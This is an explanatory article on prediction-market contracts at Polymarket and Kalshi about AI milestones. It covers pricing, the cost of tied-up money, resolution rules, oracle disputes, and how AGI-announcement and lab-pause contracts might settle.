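# Prediction market contracts on AGI announcements and AI milestones at Polymarket and Kalshi

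## What is being traded, and what does a price mean?

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, websites where people bet real money on future events by trading contracts with one another. Both list contracts on sport, elections, the economy and artificial intelligence. Users can bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), when a company will release its next model, or whether a laboratory will pause its research for safety reasons. AGI loosely means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but there is no agreed test for it. Journalists and forecasters often quote the contract prices as odds.

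Users of these sites trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1 per share, depending on whether a stated event happens. A Yes share pays if the event happens, and a No share pays if it does not. One Yes and one No share together are therefore always worth $1, and the site can create a new pair whenever two people who want opposite sides put up a dollar between them. In 2026, for example, one Polymarket user paid about $6 for 56 Yes shares at 11¢ in the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027, and another paid about $50 for 56 No shares at 89¢, according to Struct's running log of trades in that contract, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* Whoever holds the winning shares when the contract settles will collect $56.

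Holders can sell at any time before the contract resolves through the order book, which lists current offers to buy and sell. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Anyone who wants to trade immediately buys at the ask or sells at the bid, so buying a contract and selling it straight away costs the spread.

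The percentage that a site displays is often the midpoint, which the Polymarket Guide defines as the average of the highest bid and the lowest ask. For example, one contract in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is on whether Anthropic's valuation when it first sells shares to the public will fall between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3¢ and No cost 37.3¢, so a pair that pays $1 cost $1.056. Buying No is the same bet as selling Yes, so a No price of 37.3¢ means a Yes bid of 62.7¢ and a spread of 5.6¢. The site displayed 65.5%, halfway between the Yes bid and the Yes ask, though nobody was offering to trade at that price.

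People read a price as a probability because a wrong price gives someone a way to make money. If Yes costs 14¢ and a trader believes the chance is 20%, they expect a share to pay 20¢ on average, for an expected profit of 6¢, and their buying pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 5% buys No at 86¢, expects 95¢ back on average, and pushes the price of Yes down. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives this as the usual reason practitioners treat the price as an implied probability. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) writes the relationship as *p* ≈ E[*X*], where *p* is the price of a Yes share in dollars and *X* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

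The relation is approximate because it assumes that trading is cheap, that the money has no better use in the meantime and that enough well-informed people bother to trade. These assumptions seem roughly right in large, short-lived markets. Kota cites research in which, across five US presidential elections, prediction markets were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time. It's much less clear that the assumptions hold for an AGI contract with a few thousand dollars of orders.

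### The two venues

Kalshi is a US exchange whose customers trade in dollars. Kota describes it as the first exchange for event contracts regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives. Kalshi's own staff resolve each contract, meaning they decide whether the event happened, using sources the contract names in advance.

Polymarket runs on a blockchain and settles in cryptocurrency. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, a help page from January 2026, gives the site's trading fees in USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, so prices are effectively in cents. Disputed outcomes can go to a vote by holders of another token, UMA. The CFTC took enforcement action against Polymarket in January 2022, and Polymarket's main site now directs US customers to a separate one. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From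 Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, noted a report in October 2026 that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into US users' access.

Kota puts Polymarket's trading in 2025 at more than $33 billion. Gouker puts Kalshi's at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including about $68 billion involving parlays, which are bets that pay only if several outcomes all occur.

Two other sites often come up in discussions of AI forecasts. One of them, Metaculus, asks users for probabilities and scores them on accuracy, without having them bet. Like the betting sites, it publishes resolution rules, which define what counts as the event and the date by which it must happen.

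Manifold runs markets in mana, its own play money. One of them, Mantic's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, reuses a Metaculus question and pays out according to how Metaculus resolves it.

### What the AI contracts cover

Announcement contracts, which attract the most comment, pay if a company says it has achieved AGI, whether or not it has. Kalshi offers one on OpenAI with several deadlines. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the contract in a cryptocurrency app, showed a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. An announcement in 2026 would satisfy all three deadlines, so the later prices have to be at least as high as the earlier ones. Subtracting gives an 11% chance that the first announcement comes in 2027 and an 18% chance that it comes in 2028 or 2029. Polymarket's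 contract on an OpenAI announcement by the end of 2026 stood at 14¢ on 18 May 2026. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but made no formal declaration, according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

Model releases draw far more money. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, and that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting using confidential information. Such betting is bad for the companies and for whoever takes the other side, but it probably makes the price a better forecast.

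Ranking contracts pay according to which company's model is first in a public table on a given day. In June 2026, Blockchain News' *Trump eases Anthropic security fears as Polymarket odds slip to 94.7%* reported Polymarket prices of 94.7% for Anthropic, 3.65% for Google and 2.0% for OpenAI in what appears to be a ranking contract. It was due on 30 June, and $16.06 million had been traded. Benchmark contracts pay according to whether a model reaches a stated score on a fixed test before a deadline, such as 90% on a set of mathematics problems by the end of the year.

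In December 2024, Kalshi opened a contract on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would pause any AI training or development for safety reasons. Longterm Wiki puts its trading volume at about $27,000 by February 2026, and the price was 13% by June 2026, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. The financial terms, set out in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, are standard for these contracts. They include a settlement value of $1.00, price steps of 1¢, and a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per member, which is a threshold for the exchange's scrutiny of large holdings.

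Polymarket also had a shorter-dated version, and on 10 October 2026 it advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that this was too high to ignore because the bettors had real money at risk. The article did not give the amount, which investors should want to know first.

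Contracts on regulation can attract very little trading. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5, and Polymarket opened a contract on whether the government would lift the order. Struct (2026) recorded $334 of trading on one of the contract's deadlines, in 21 transactions among 14 traders.

### Thin trading

Total trading in Polymarket's 2026 AGI contract had reached $68,800 by 18 May 2026, according to Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page of statistics on the contract. Traders bet nearly $10 million on a single OpenAI release, about 145 times as much. This difference matters a good deal for how seriously to take the prices. Both figures overstate the money at stake, because volume counts every sale, so a share that changes hands ten times is counted ten times.

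The 2025 version of the AGI contract did somewhat better, drawing $358,000 from about 1,000 traders, according to Struct. The average transaction was about $68, and the Yes price had fallen to 0.1¢ by the end.

On that day in May, Orrery showed $10 of trading in the previous 24 hours and about $9,100 of orders waiting in the book. The price rose by half a cent over the same 24 hours. A midpoint can move without a trade because it changes whenever someone adds or withdraws the best order on either side, so a rise that small may mean only that one person cancelled an offer. Someone with a strong opinion, or an interest in the headline, could have moved the price much further with a few thousand dollars. If the new price was badly wrong, other traders would have had a reason to push it back, but they had little money to win by doing so, and nobody may have been paying attention.

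### The cost of tied-up money

Contracts with distant deadlines have another problem that heavier trading would not fix. For example, a hypothetical contract on whether any company will announce AGI before 2030 might have a bid of 68¢ and an ask of 72¢, which most people would report as a 70% chance. In early June 2026, its deadline would be 3.57 years away. This example assumes that a trader's money could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere and that there are no trading fees.

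Someone who buys Yes pays 72¢ now. In the other investment, that 72¢ would grow to 72 × 1.04^3.57, or about 83¢, by the deadline. Buying Yes therefore beats the other investment only if the true chance of an announcement is above about 83%. Someone who buys No pays 32¢ (a dollar less the 68¢ bid), which would have grown to about 37¢. Buying No beats the other investment only if the chance of no announcement is above about 37%, meaning the chance of an announcement is below about 63%.

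If the true chance is anywhere between 63% and 83%, a trader who knew it would do better to leave their money where it was than to correct the quoted price of 70%. The price is therefore consistent with any informed opinion in that range.

More generally, write *b* for the bid and *a* for the ask, both in dollars, and *g* for the amount to which a dollar invested elsewhere would grow by the deadline. No correction is profitable while the true probability *q* satisfies

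1 − (1 − *b*)*g* < *q* < *ag*

and the width of this band is *g*(1 + *a* − *b*) − 1. Here *g* is about 1.15, so the band is nearly 20 points wide. With no spread at all it would still be 15 points wide, so most of the looseness comes from the waiting. The calculation is slightly unfair to buyers of Yes, who get their dollar early if the announcement comes early and the contract then closes, as Kalshi's lab-pause contract does. If they could count on an announcement about halfway through the period, their threshold would be about 77%.

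Kalshi pays interest on open positions, which reduces the cost of waiting. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced a rate of 4.05% on both cash and positions from 10 October 2024. Kalshi says the current rate is 3.50% for eligible US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. At that rate, a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere gives up only about half a percentage point a year. The thresholds in the example become roughly 67% and 73%, and most of the remaining gap between them comes from the spread.

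I'd expect the real band to be wider than that for many traders.

Kalshi can change the rate at any time, so a buyer in 2026 can't count on earning 3.50% in 2029. Traders also differ in what they could earn elsewhere. For someone who expects shares to return 8% a year, the band is again about 63% to 84%, even with Kalshi's interest. People who expect AGI soon may well expect more than 8% from shares in AI companies.

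Polymarket pays interest much more selectively. In March 2026 it offered 4% a year on positions in 13 listed contracts, saying this was "to keep long-term pricing accurate". All 13 were political, covering US elections, the departure of national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine. Traders in its AI contracts received no interest on the money they had tied up.

For an unlikely event, that cost falls mostly on the people who bet against it. With Polymarket's 2026 AGI contract at 14¢ in May and a spread of 1¢, a buyer of No had to tie up about 86.5¢ until the end of December to win 13.5¢. If that money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, buying No was worthwhile only for someone who put the chance of an announcement below about 11%. Buying Yes was worthwhile above about 15%. The price could therefore be up to three points too high before anyone had a reason to buy No, but only about one point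 too low before anyone had a reason to buy Yes.

Tied-up money also helps explain why the two sites can disagree. Gebele and Matthes matched contracts across ten venues, using more than 100,000 events from 2018 to 2025, and found that prices for equivalent contracts differed by 2–4% on average, even in busy markets. They attribute the gaps mainly to structural obstacles. A trader can't cancel a Yes on one site against a No on another, and has to hold both until resolution. The AGI contracts fit this pattern. In late 2025, The Information reported prices of 11% to 15% across Kalshi and Polymarket for OpenAI to announce AGI the following year. If a trader could have bought at those prices, Yes at 11¢ on one site and No at 85¢ on the other would have cost 96¢ and paid $1, provided that both sites resolved the question the same way. That is a profit of about 4% over roughly a year, about the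 same as the money would have earned in the 4% investment.

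## How are AI contracts worded, and who decides the outcome?

The same question can resolve differently at Kalshi and Polymarket because each site writes its own resolution rules and applies them in its own way. Polymarket tells users to read a contract's rules before trading, because the rules, not the title, determine who gets paid.

### A Kalshi contract, field by field

Kalshi writes its contracts on a standard form. One example is Kalshi's *Will existential AI risk be mentioned at a White House briefing meeting* (2024), which the exchange filed with the CFTC on 19 December 2024 and planned to open for trading the next day. Its main fields are these:

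| Field | Entry for this contract |
|---|---|
| Underlying (the material that decides the outcome) | Releases on the White House Briefing Room website |
| Source agency | The White House |
| Payout criterion | A post on that website mentions existential risk from AI after the contract opens and before the deadline |
| Expiration | 10:00 am Eastern time on the deadline, or earlier if the event happens first |
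| Settlement | $1.00 per winning share, by the day after expiration unless Kalshi is reviewing the outcome |
| Contingencies | Kalshi may start a review "at its sole discretion", and may determine the payouts itself if nobody can establish the outcome on the expiration date |

The contract's title refers to a briefing, but its payout criterion covers any post on the Briefing Room website. If a press secretary warned of human extinction from the podium, the remark would count toward a Yes payout only if the White House posted a transcript or other text containing it. A written statement on the site would count even without a briefing.

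Kalshi defines existential AI risk as an explicitly stated concern that advanced AI could cause human extinction, permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, or bring about an irreversible catastrophe that threatens the survival of civilization. Its examples of phrases that count include "AI threat to human existence," "The risk that AI kills us all," and "existential AI risk" itself. It lists "AI poses serious challenges" and "AI could disrupt many jobs" as phrases that don't count.

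These examples cover the easy cases. The outcome would be harder to decide if an official said in a posted transcript that talk of existential AI risk is overblown, because the official would have used the listed phrase but hardly stated a concern. It's also unclear whether a journalist's question containing the phrase would count, because Kalshi doesn't specify who has to mention it.

This contract is only loosely about AI policy. It would pay out on a single alarmed sentence with no policy behind it, but Congress could pass a strict AI law without triggering a payout. It is unclear how Kalshi settled the contract.

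### Listing without permission

Kalshi could open the contract a day after filing because it didn't need the CFTC's approval. Under self-certification, an exchange declares that a contract complies with the law and then lists it. Congress created this route in 2000 and dropped a test of whether contracts served an economic purpose, according to a court brief of October 2025 reprinted in the *2026 Membership Book* (2026). The CFTC can suspend a listing in certain circumstances. An exchange can also ask for approval first, which the CFTC has to give unless the contract would violate the law or the CFTC's regulations.

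Only part of a filing is public. For the White House contract, Kalshi published the terms and its certification. It kept confidential the appendices on the source agency and on compliance with the core principles, which are the basic legal standards for exchanges.

In July 2026 the CFTC's market oversight staff told exchanges to stop submitting broad templates that cover many possible contracts at once. The staff said they could not tell from such filings whether the exchange had properly evaluated each contract's settlement method and data sources, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Self-Certification of Event Contracts*, adds that some exchanges had bundled contracts with different settlement sources into one certification. Exchanges may still certify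 closely related contracts as a class. The CFTC made that easier earlier in the year by accepting a single set of documents for them, according to Markets Media.

Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms seem close to what the staff objected to. The company, the model and the deadline are all blanks, whereas the White House terms leave only the deadline open. The source agency is whichever company is filled in. The same text would cover a release by OpenAI, whose announcements reporters check within minutes, or by an obscure laboratory whose announcements nobody checks.

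### Kalshi's own decision

When a contract expires, Kalshi's staff decide the outcome by comparing the rules with the information from the source. Kalshi's help page *Market Outcomes* says this takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the source's data arrive. Traders can send a "Request to Settle", but this is only a suggestion, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. If the outcome is ambiguous or traders dispute it, an Outcome Review Committee drawn from Kalshi's board can make a binding decision. Traders cannot appeal to an independent body.

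Kalshi can also settle a contract at its last traded price if it considers the outcome unresolvable. If that price were 30¢, holders of Yes would get 30¢ a share and holders of No 70¢. Kalshi did this in early 2026 with a contract that had drawn about $21.7 million in trading before the person it concerned died, and then added the practice to its rulebook (DeFi Rate, *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*). This may divide the money fairly, but it doesn't show whether the contract's price was a good forecast.

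Kalshi's staff can interpret contract rules quite literally. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes a Kalshi contract on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The New York Times published a figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi settled on the first figure because its rules called for a number from a major news source, and the first figure met that requirement. Kalshi's AI contracts exclude revisions made after expiration, so if a laboratory or leaderboard corrected an error the next day, the correction presumably would not change the payout.

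### Polymarket's optimistic oracle

Polymarket leaves most of its outcomes to a system run by UMA, whose token holders act as the final court. The system is "optimistic" in that it accepts a proposed outcome unless someone objects. Polymarket describes the steps as follows:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. Other people have two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
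3. A dispute opens a second round, with a new proposal and another chance to object.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, both sides submit evidence on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours. UMA token holders then vote, which takes about another 48 hours.

An undisputed contract can therefore settle in about two hours, while a vote takes the total to between four and six days.

A successful proposer gets the bond back with a $2 reward, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*. Someone who is right with probability *p* and has nothing else at stake has an expected profit of 2*p* − 750(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive only if *p* is above 750/752, or about 99.7%. However, people who hold winning shares also want their money quickly, which may tempt them to propose too soon. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the disputes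 they examined arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the specified resolution time.

UMA voters judge a proposal on what people knew when the proposer submitted it, so an early Yes fails even if the event happens the next day. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* gives the example of a contract on whether Andy Byron, head of the software company Astronomer, would resign. Traders proposed an outcome and disputed it twice on 18 July. Astronomer confirmed the resignation on 19 July, and the price went to 100¢, but nobody could submit a new proposal until voters had settled the earlier disputes.

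Polymarket doesn't vote, but it can publish clarifications of the rules after trading has begun. Voters are supposed to take them into account, and Polymarket says a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of the question.

### Can large token holders sway the vote?

The main criticism of this system is that people with a lot of UMA tokens can decide votes in which they also have money at stake. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter has a reason to vote as they expect the others to. Usually that means voting for the true answer, because it is the obvious one to agree on. But if a few large holders clearly favour the wrong answer, a small holder who cares only about keeping their tokens is better off voting with them.

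If an event clearly hasn't happened and Yes has fallen to 2¢, someone could buy 500,000 Yes shares for $10,000 and collect $500,000 if they could swing the vote to Yes. A scandal would probably reduce the value of UMA tokens, which gives large holders some reason to vote honestly. Liu and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't depend on how much an attacker gains from a particular contract, and that it doesn't compensate the traders who lost.

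In the standard example, from March 2025, UMA voters resolved a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal as Yes, although no qualifying agreement existed. Traders had put about $7 million through the contract. According to Astral Codex Ten, a group of Yes holders pressed their case when they expected Polymarket's staff to be out of the office. An employee recommended No two minutes before voting ended, saw that it was too late to change the result, and switched the recommendation to Yes.

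Polymarket usually responds to complaints about resolution by saying it is working on clearer rules. Its staff have told Astral Codex Ten's author that this work leaves them too busy to add the features he asks for. Of the cases he reviews, he considers only the mineral contract a real breakdown and the others honest disagreements over ambiguous wording. He notes that the site resolves about a thousand contracts a month. That seems a fair defence of the system's overall record, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the March 2025 vote went wrong even though Polymarket's employee had initially read the rules correctly.

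Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who posts a bond send a suspicious vote to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the tokens of people who voted for a false outcome. Kalshi doesn't use voters, but its traders have to trust the company instead.

Most AI contracts are probably too small to be worth attacking. Their bigger risk is ordinary disagreement about wording, which also affects far larger contracts. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran went into dispute in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement was "permanent".

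### Which model is "top"?

Ranking contracts leave less room for argument, but traders may have to read well into the rules to find which ranking applies. Solflare's *Top AI model in April?* (2026) displayed a Kalshi contract on whether claude-opus-4-6-thinking, an Anthropic model, would be "the top-ranked AI model" at 10:00 am Eastern time on 30 April. The rules specify further down that the ranking is the LM Arena leaderboard, with a setting called style control removed. LM Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the models' scores. Style control adjusts the scores for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer better in substance.

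The style control setting matters when the leading models' scores are close. In *AI Benchmark Digest* on 18 April, Doroshenko (2026) listed the newer claude-opus-4-7-thinking at 1,505 points on the text leaderboard and the older claude-opus-4-6-thinking at 1,502. But on 29 April the older model was priced at 95¢ in a similar Polymarket contract for 1 May, according to Orrery's page on that contract. The older model may have led with style control off, or the scores may have changed by then.

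Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms use the leaderboard's "Rank (UB)" column, which allows for sampling error, so models a few points apart can tie for first place. The higher score breaks the tie, then the larger number of votes, then the earlier release date. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a separate set of terms for betting on companies, has no tie-break and withholds the payout if a company's model ties "with another LLM". Under a literal reading, two Anthropic models could tie for first place and Anthropic would still not count as the leader.

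Polymarket's version for 17 April used the table's score column as of noon, two hours later in the day than Kalshi's, and broke ties alphabetically, according to Struct's page on the contract. Two contracts that both seem to be about which model is best could therefore pay out on different models. Polymarket has resolved its 17 April contract, but it is unclear how Kalshi settled its April one.

Precise rules also give a lot of power to whoever maintains the source used to resolve the contract. Astral Codex Ten recounts a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, which depended on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before resolution, the institute's map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. Polymarket resolved the contract as Yes, and the institute later called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. Kalshi bars employees of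 its source agencies from trading, which removes one motive for tampering if Kalshi can enforce the ban.

### When is a model released?

Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) opened on 1 August 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that a model called Astra would be its next major release. Traders could bet on five deadlines between 15 August and 31 October. For Yes to win, OpenAI had to make the model available to the general public. An open beta or an open rolling waitlist would count, but private access would not. A product called GPT-6 would qualify only if OpenAI or credible reporting confirmed that it was Astra under a new name. In mid-August the price was 13¢ for release by the end of the month, 40¢ for 15 September and 78¢ for 30 September.

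On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra for "a limited set of organizations", with paying ChatGPT users to follow "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Access was private that first day, so the launch shouldn't have counted. Polymarket's page for a contract on the next version, *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), also described the launch as a limited preview.

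Within days, some ChatGPT Plus subscribers had access to Astra as OpenAI gradually rolled it out, according to Notebookcheck. Anyone can buy a Plus subscription, so this looks like availability to the general public. If so, the two August deadlines should have resolved No and the three later ones Yes, but it is unclear how Polymarket settled them. No deadline fell between the preview and the wider release, so the correct outcomes were the same whichever one counted. Someone who proposed Yes on 3 September could still have lost their $750 bond for proposing it a few days too early.

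Kalshi's model-release terms exclude a closed beta but count a release "to only some paid members". If the organisations in the preview were paying customers, a trader could argue that Astra met Kalshi's terms on the first day, before it met Polymarket's.

### What counts as a pause?

Kalshi's contract on a safety pause has much looser wording. Yes wins if any of four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, "have paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, "for safety reasons". Kalshi decides the outcome from the companies' releases and reporting by The New York Times. The contract sets no minimum pause length or model size. Taken literally, its terms would be met if one of the companies announced that a team had stopped one experiment for an afternoon for safety reasons.

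On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The announcement came from Anthropic, one of the contract's source agencies, and improving alignment is clearly a safety reason.

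It's less obvious that Anthropic "paused" anything, because it postponed a pretraining run it hadn't started rather than stopping one underway. But the contract also covers development, and engineers start developing a model well before they pretrain it. Smaller-scale research continued, but this doesn't help No holders much, because pausing any one model is enough for Yes. Yes seems the better reading, though Kalshi could defend a decision for No.

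OpenAI may have met the condition months earlier. According to the background text on Polymarket's Astra page, OpenAI paused some internal activities in August after early tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. If those activities included research or development, Kalshi's terms would have required it to end the contract then and pay Yes holders. It is unclear whether Kalshi has paid out on either event.

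Polymarket's contract on a pause by Anthropic, priced at 40% on 10 October, ran only to the end of that month, so the November announcement came too late to count. It is also unclear how Polymarket settled the contract. 24/7 Wall St. gave no resolution rules, only a one-line description: Anthropic "pauses AI training by end of month". That could mean putting off one training run or stopping training altogether, and a 40% chance of a delay should worry an investor in data centres much less than the same chance of a complete stop.

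## What happens when the outcome turns on the word AGI?

Unlike "pause", AGI has no ordinary meaning that traders can argue from. A contract on whether AGI exists would leave Kalshi's staff or UMA's voters to decide a question that divides AI researchers, so both sites ask whether a company announces that it has AGI. People who disagree completely about what AGI is can still agree on whether OpenAI claimed to have it by a deadline.

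The price is then a forecast of whether OpenAI will announce AGI, so an AGI it kept secret wouldn't count. In January 2025, rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly played them down, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. Even if the rumours had been true, Polymarket's 2025 contract would have paid holders of Yes only if OpenAI had confirmed them. OpenAI never did, and the final prices in Struct's log indicate that the contract ended No.

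The gap between announcing and achieving can be large. Write *G* for the event that OpenAI has AGI by the deadline, on whatever definition the reader prefers, and *A* for the event that it announces AGI by then. The price estimates P(*A*), and

P(*A*) = P(*A* | *G*) × P(*G*) + P(*A* | not *G*) × (1 − P(*G*))

In May 2026, the price at Polymarket was 14¢. Someone who thinks OpenAI would have a 90% chance of announcing AGI if it had it, and a 1% chance if it didn't, should infer from that price a 15% chance that OpenAI will have AGI. Someone who expects more secrecy, and puts the two figures at 20% and 2%, should infer a 67% chance from the same price. The market can't be used to determine which assumptions are right.

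Kalshi's titles refer to when OpenAI, or any company, will "achieve" AGI, but under the rules the contracts pay out on an announcement. A journalist who reads only the title could easily report a 44% chance that OpenAI will achieve AGI before 2030, when the figure is for the chance that OpenAI will announce it before then.

### Three versions of the rule

Polymarket and Kalshi word their AGI rules in at least three ways. Orrery reproduces Polymarket's rule for 2026, Solflare lists Kalshi's short rule for OpenAI, and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives a much longer Kalshi rule that covers every company.

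| | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must announce | OpenAI or "an official representative" | OpenAI | Any publicly traded company, or a private one that at least two of the listed business news sources have covered |
| What they must announce | That it "has created" AGI | That "they have attained AGI" | "Explicitly", that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI |
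| Phrases that don't count | None listed | None listed | "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI", "toward AGI" |
| Sources | Mainly OpenAI, but also "a consensus of credible reporting" | OpenAI | The company, its US securities filings and 19 news organisations |
| Last deadline | End of 2026 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |

Polymarket doesn't define who counts as an official representative. The chief executive surely does and a junior researcher posting on X probably doesn't, but many people fall between those two cases. Kalshi's short rule doesn't mention representatives, which leaves open who can speak for the company. A play-money market on Manifold, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, was clearer, accepting a claim from "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". It also required only a claim, which seems a lower bar than the announcement required by Polymarket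 and Kalshi.

None of the three rules in the table specifies whether a personal opinion counts as an announcement. Kalshi's long rule comes closest, because it requires an explicit statement about the company. That requirement may be too strict. If OpenAI published "Astra is AGI", a literal reader could object that the sentence describes a model rather than something the company has achieved.

The rules also leave AGI undefined, and OpenAI has used more than one definition. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while elsewhere it has described AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the second definition doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what. This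 mostly doesn't matter for an announcement contract, because the payout depends on OpenAI using the word, correctly or not.

Holders of Yes under Kalshi's long rule could lose if OpenAI announced superintelligence without mentioning AGI. Nearly everyone would take the announcement to include AGI, but it would lack the sentence the rule requires. Altman has said that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. Traders call someone who makes a prescient bet and loses it on a technicality a "rulescuck," according to Astral Codex Ten.

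Kalshi's any-company contract has the opposite weakness, because a start-up with a couple of articles about its fundraising could trigger the payout by claiming AGI. In June 2026 the contract's price implied a 71% chance of an announcement before 2030, compared with 44% for OpenAI alone in April. If both prices came from the same day and both contracts used the same standard, the 27-point difference would be the chance that some other company announces AGI and OpenAI doesn't. Rivals such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic presumably account for much of that difference. But some of it may be the chance that a small company will claim AGI to get attention, which would be weak evidence of progress in AI.

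### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, while briefing reporters on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman made several remarks about AGI, some more committal than others. The remarks tested all of this wording, though as far as anyone knows he didn't intend them to.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quoted Brockman's firmest statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, reported that he also left it "up to the reader to decide". He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single moment he once expected, and that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026). He thought people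 looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to "about this model".

A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to an account from The New Stack that Siegler quotes, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with the line about the AGI era.

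Under Polymarket's rule, holders of Yes have a decent case. A company president presenting a new model to the press is an official representative by any ordinary standard, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* described Brockman as "the face" of the announcement. He said he thought they were there, and Polymarket doesn't require a formal or written declaration. Some of the reporting also supports Yes. The Next Web put AGI's arrival in its headline, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributed to OpenAI itself the view that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI.

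Holders of No can reply that people don't usually announce something and then invite the audience to decide whether it is true. Brockman's "we" is also ambiguous, because everyone alive could be "in the AGI era", whereas the rule requires OpenAI to have created an AGI. Most importantly, a reporter gave him the chance to make the announcement and he didn't take it.

The press also disagreed about what had happened. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) said people could eventually come to see Astra as the arrival of AGI, a much weaker claim than The Next Web's headline. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that grades the wording of contracts, had given this contract a C in early June because it relies on multiple sources and has no rule for when they disagree. No seems the better reading, mainly because of Brockman's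 answer to the direct question, but a vote for Yes would not be shocking.

Under **Kalshi's short rule**, there is a case for Yes because Brockman's "there" is close enough to "attained", and OpenAI's president should be able to speak for OpenAI. But the rule accepts only OpenAI as a source, and Brockman's remarks came from a closed briefing and reached the public through journalists. The rule also has no phrase about representatives that would turn one executive's view into the company's, so his "for me personally" weakens the Yes case more than it does at Polymarket. Kalshi's staff could comfortably defend No.

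No is clearly the better answer under **Kalshi's any-company rule**. The best evidence for Yes is a report by Axios, one of the listed sources, that Brockman "personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI". "Reached" is one of the four verbs in the rule, but it is Axios's paraphrase, and Brockman doesn't explicitly say in his quoted remarks that OpenAI has AGI. "AGI era" isn't on the list of excluded phrases, but an unlisted phrase can still fail to qualify.

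The following Monday Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the publicly traded chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release. His post was blunter than anything Brockman had said, but it shouldn't count because the rule requires a company to announce its own achievement, and Huang was praising another company's model.

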